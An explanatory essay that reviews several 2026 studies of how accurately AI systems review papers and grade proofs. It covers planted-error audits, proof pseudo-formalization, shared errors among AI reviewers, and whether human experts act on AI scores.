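A person who can't judge critiques or debates may have to rely on an AI reviewer's verdict, so the accuracy of AI reviewers matters. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. Each reviewer also saw a version of every paper with no planted errors.

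Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. Skepthical combines several models with programs that check calculations, and retrieves cited papers to see whether they support the claims. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent that can write and run programs. Some systems received a single sentence asking for a referee report, and others received nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The table shows six of the results.

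| System and instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
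| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The best systems found a much larger share of errors than the human peer reviewers in earlier experiments, who found between a quarter and a third of the errors. But the papers and errors were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The last two columns give the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly false, not *f*, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and only three of them were clearly false. Many of the others pointed to real faults that were already in the papers. With about seven flags per paper, someone who rejected every flagged paper would probably reject nearly all 15. As with the AI reviews that Kirgis and colleagues' agents received, someone still has to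 decide which faults matter.

Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the more capable systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general matters. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics will have difficulty telling which of the mathematical flags to ignore.

Given a one-sentence instruction, Claude Code read the paper and replied without running any programs. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found more than twice as many errors. A layperson who only briefly asks an AI system to review a paper may get a report that looks complete but is based on a much weaker check.

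Claude Code didn't look up the cited papers even with the long instructions, although it could have. It found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the sources, found 46.7%. In machine learning, the two did about equally well. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned enough of that literature to recognise many false citations.

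AI systems planted the errors, and a panel of AI models judged whether each reviewer had found them. One of the researchers checked the panel's verdicts for a single paper and agreed with 96% of them. The reviewers were based on models that companies have since replaced, so current systems may do better.

### AI graders on research proofs

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make long proofs easier for an AI system to check. A model rewrites the proof as short blocks in ordinary language, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results used in the block are correct.

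In one competition proof, an early result established that a set of numbers never contained both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the method put the earlier result and the later step next to each other, and the model caught it.

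Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 submissions from First Proof's second batch. The human referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and none in the other three. With the method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors in one run, compared with 54% when it checked the proofs without rewriting them. For every ten errors it found with the method, it raised about three objections that matched nothing in the referees' reports.

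These results don't show how often the method would reject a correct proof. Three correct proofs are too few to estimate that, and the researchers counted errors and objections instead of verdicts on whole proofs. They also kept only submissions on which the referees agreed, and those may have been easier to grade.

The method did worse on a larger set of 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced corrections. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, it still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The rewriting step can also change what a proof claims, as happens with translations into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and repair differences, but the model may miss some.

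*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of three AI graders and human experts on a larger set of whole proofs, from a number theory competition. The experts sorted the proofs into correct, partly correct and seriously flawed, and the graders agreed with them on 66.2% of the written proofs. When the graders read AI summaries of possible problems before grading, misses fell from 7.1% of all verdicts to 4.9%. But they also rejected more correct proofs, and agreement fell slightly to 63.3%.

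The summaries helped more with the computer code that supported the proofs. Without summaries, the graders agreed with the experts on the code 54.2% of the time, no better than giving every submission the most common verdict. The summaries raised agreement to 63.3% and cut misses from 23.6% of verdicts to 11.7%.

### Errors that models share

Asking a second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this when AI systems do safety research. It happened in Zietsman's experiments, where all four AI reviewers missed the medical coding rule in every run.

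AI reviewers also tend to raise the same objections as one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

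The study measured which points reviewers raised, not which errors they missed. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make no more than five criticisms each, which may have led them to raise the same prominent points. Even so, a second AI reviewer probably adds fewer new points than a second human would. The AI reviewers also shared weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't have, such as a limited grasp of the usual methods in a small field. An outsider is unlikely to notice or correct the resulting mistakes.

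AI reviewers don't always miss the same errors, though. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91%, with almost no correlation between which ones they found. Together they would have missed only about 2%. Both used Claude models but followed different procedures. Using reviewers that work in different ways may therefore help more than asking similar ones again.

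Shared errors can also distort the measurements. In the study by Sorani and colleagues, experts evaluated the proofs in full themselves, but they read AI summaries of the submissions and used another AI system, Codex, to help check them. If the experts and the AI graders overlooked the same flaw, their verdicts would count as agreement on a correct proof.

### Whether people act on what they see

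In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied how people with teaching experience used an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve of these experts first scored twelve videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points, and they could analyze 26 of these planted errors.

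The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they clearly disagreed with the score, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. If 20% of the AI's scores were wrong and people discarded every score the experts disagreed with, about 13% of the remaining scores would be wrong.

However, the experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty AI score without changing their own.

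This is weak evidence that people notice faults but fail to act on them. The experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so someone who rejected a false AI score had no reason to change their own good score. A better test would be to ask the experts to correct the AI's score before anyone used it, and count how often they let through a score they disagreed with.

The experts' average error did fall from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's real scores, although some of this may be due to scoring the videos a second time. The AI could also catch mistakes the experts had missed. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI pointed out that cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. All twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video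 alone, and one wrote that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. Once they saw the AI's objection, the experts could have checked it in a textbook.
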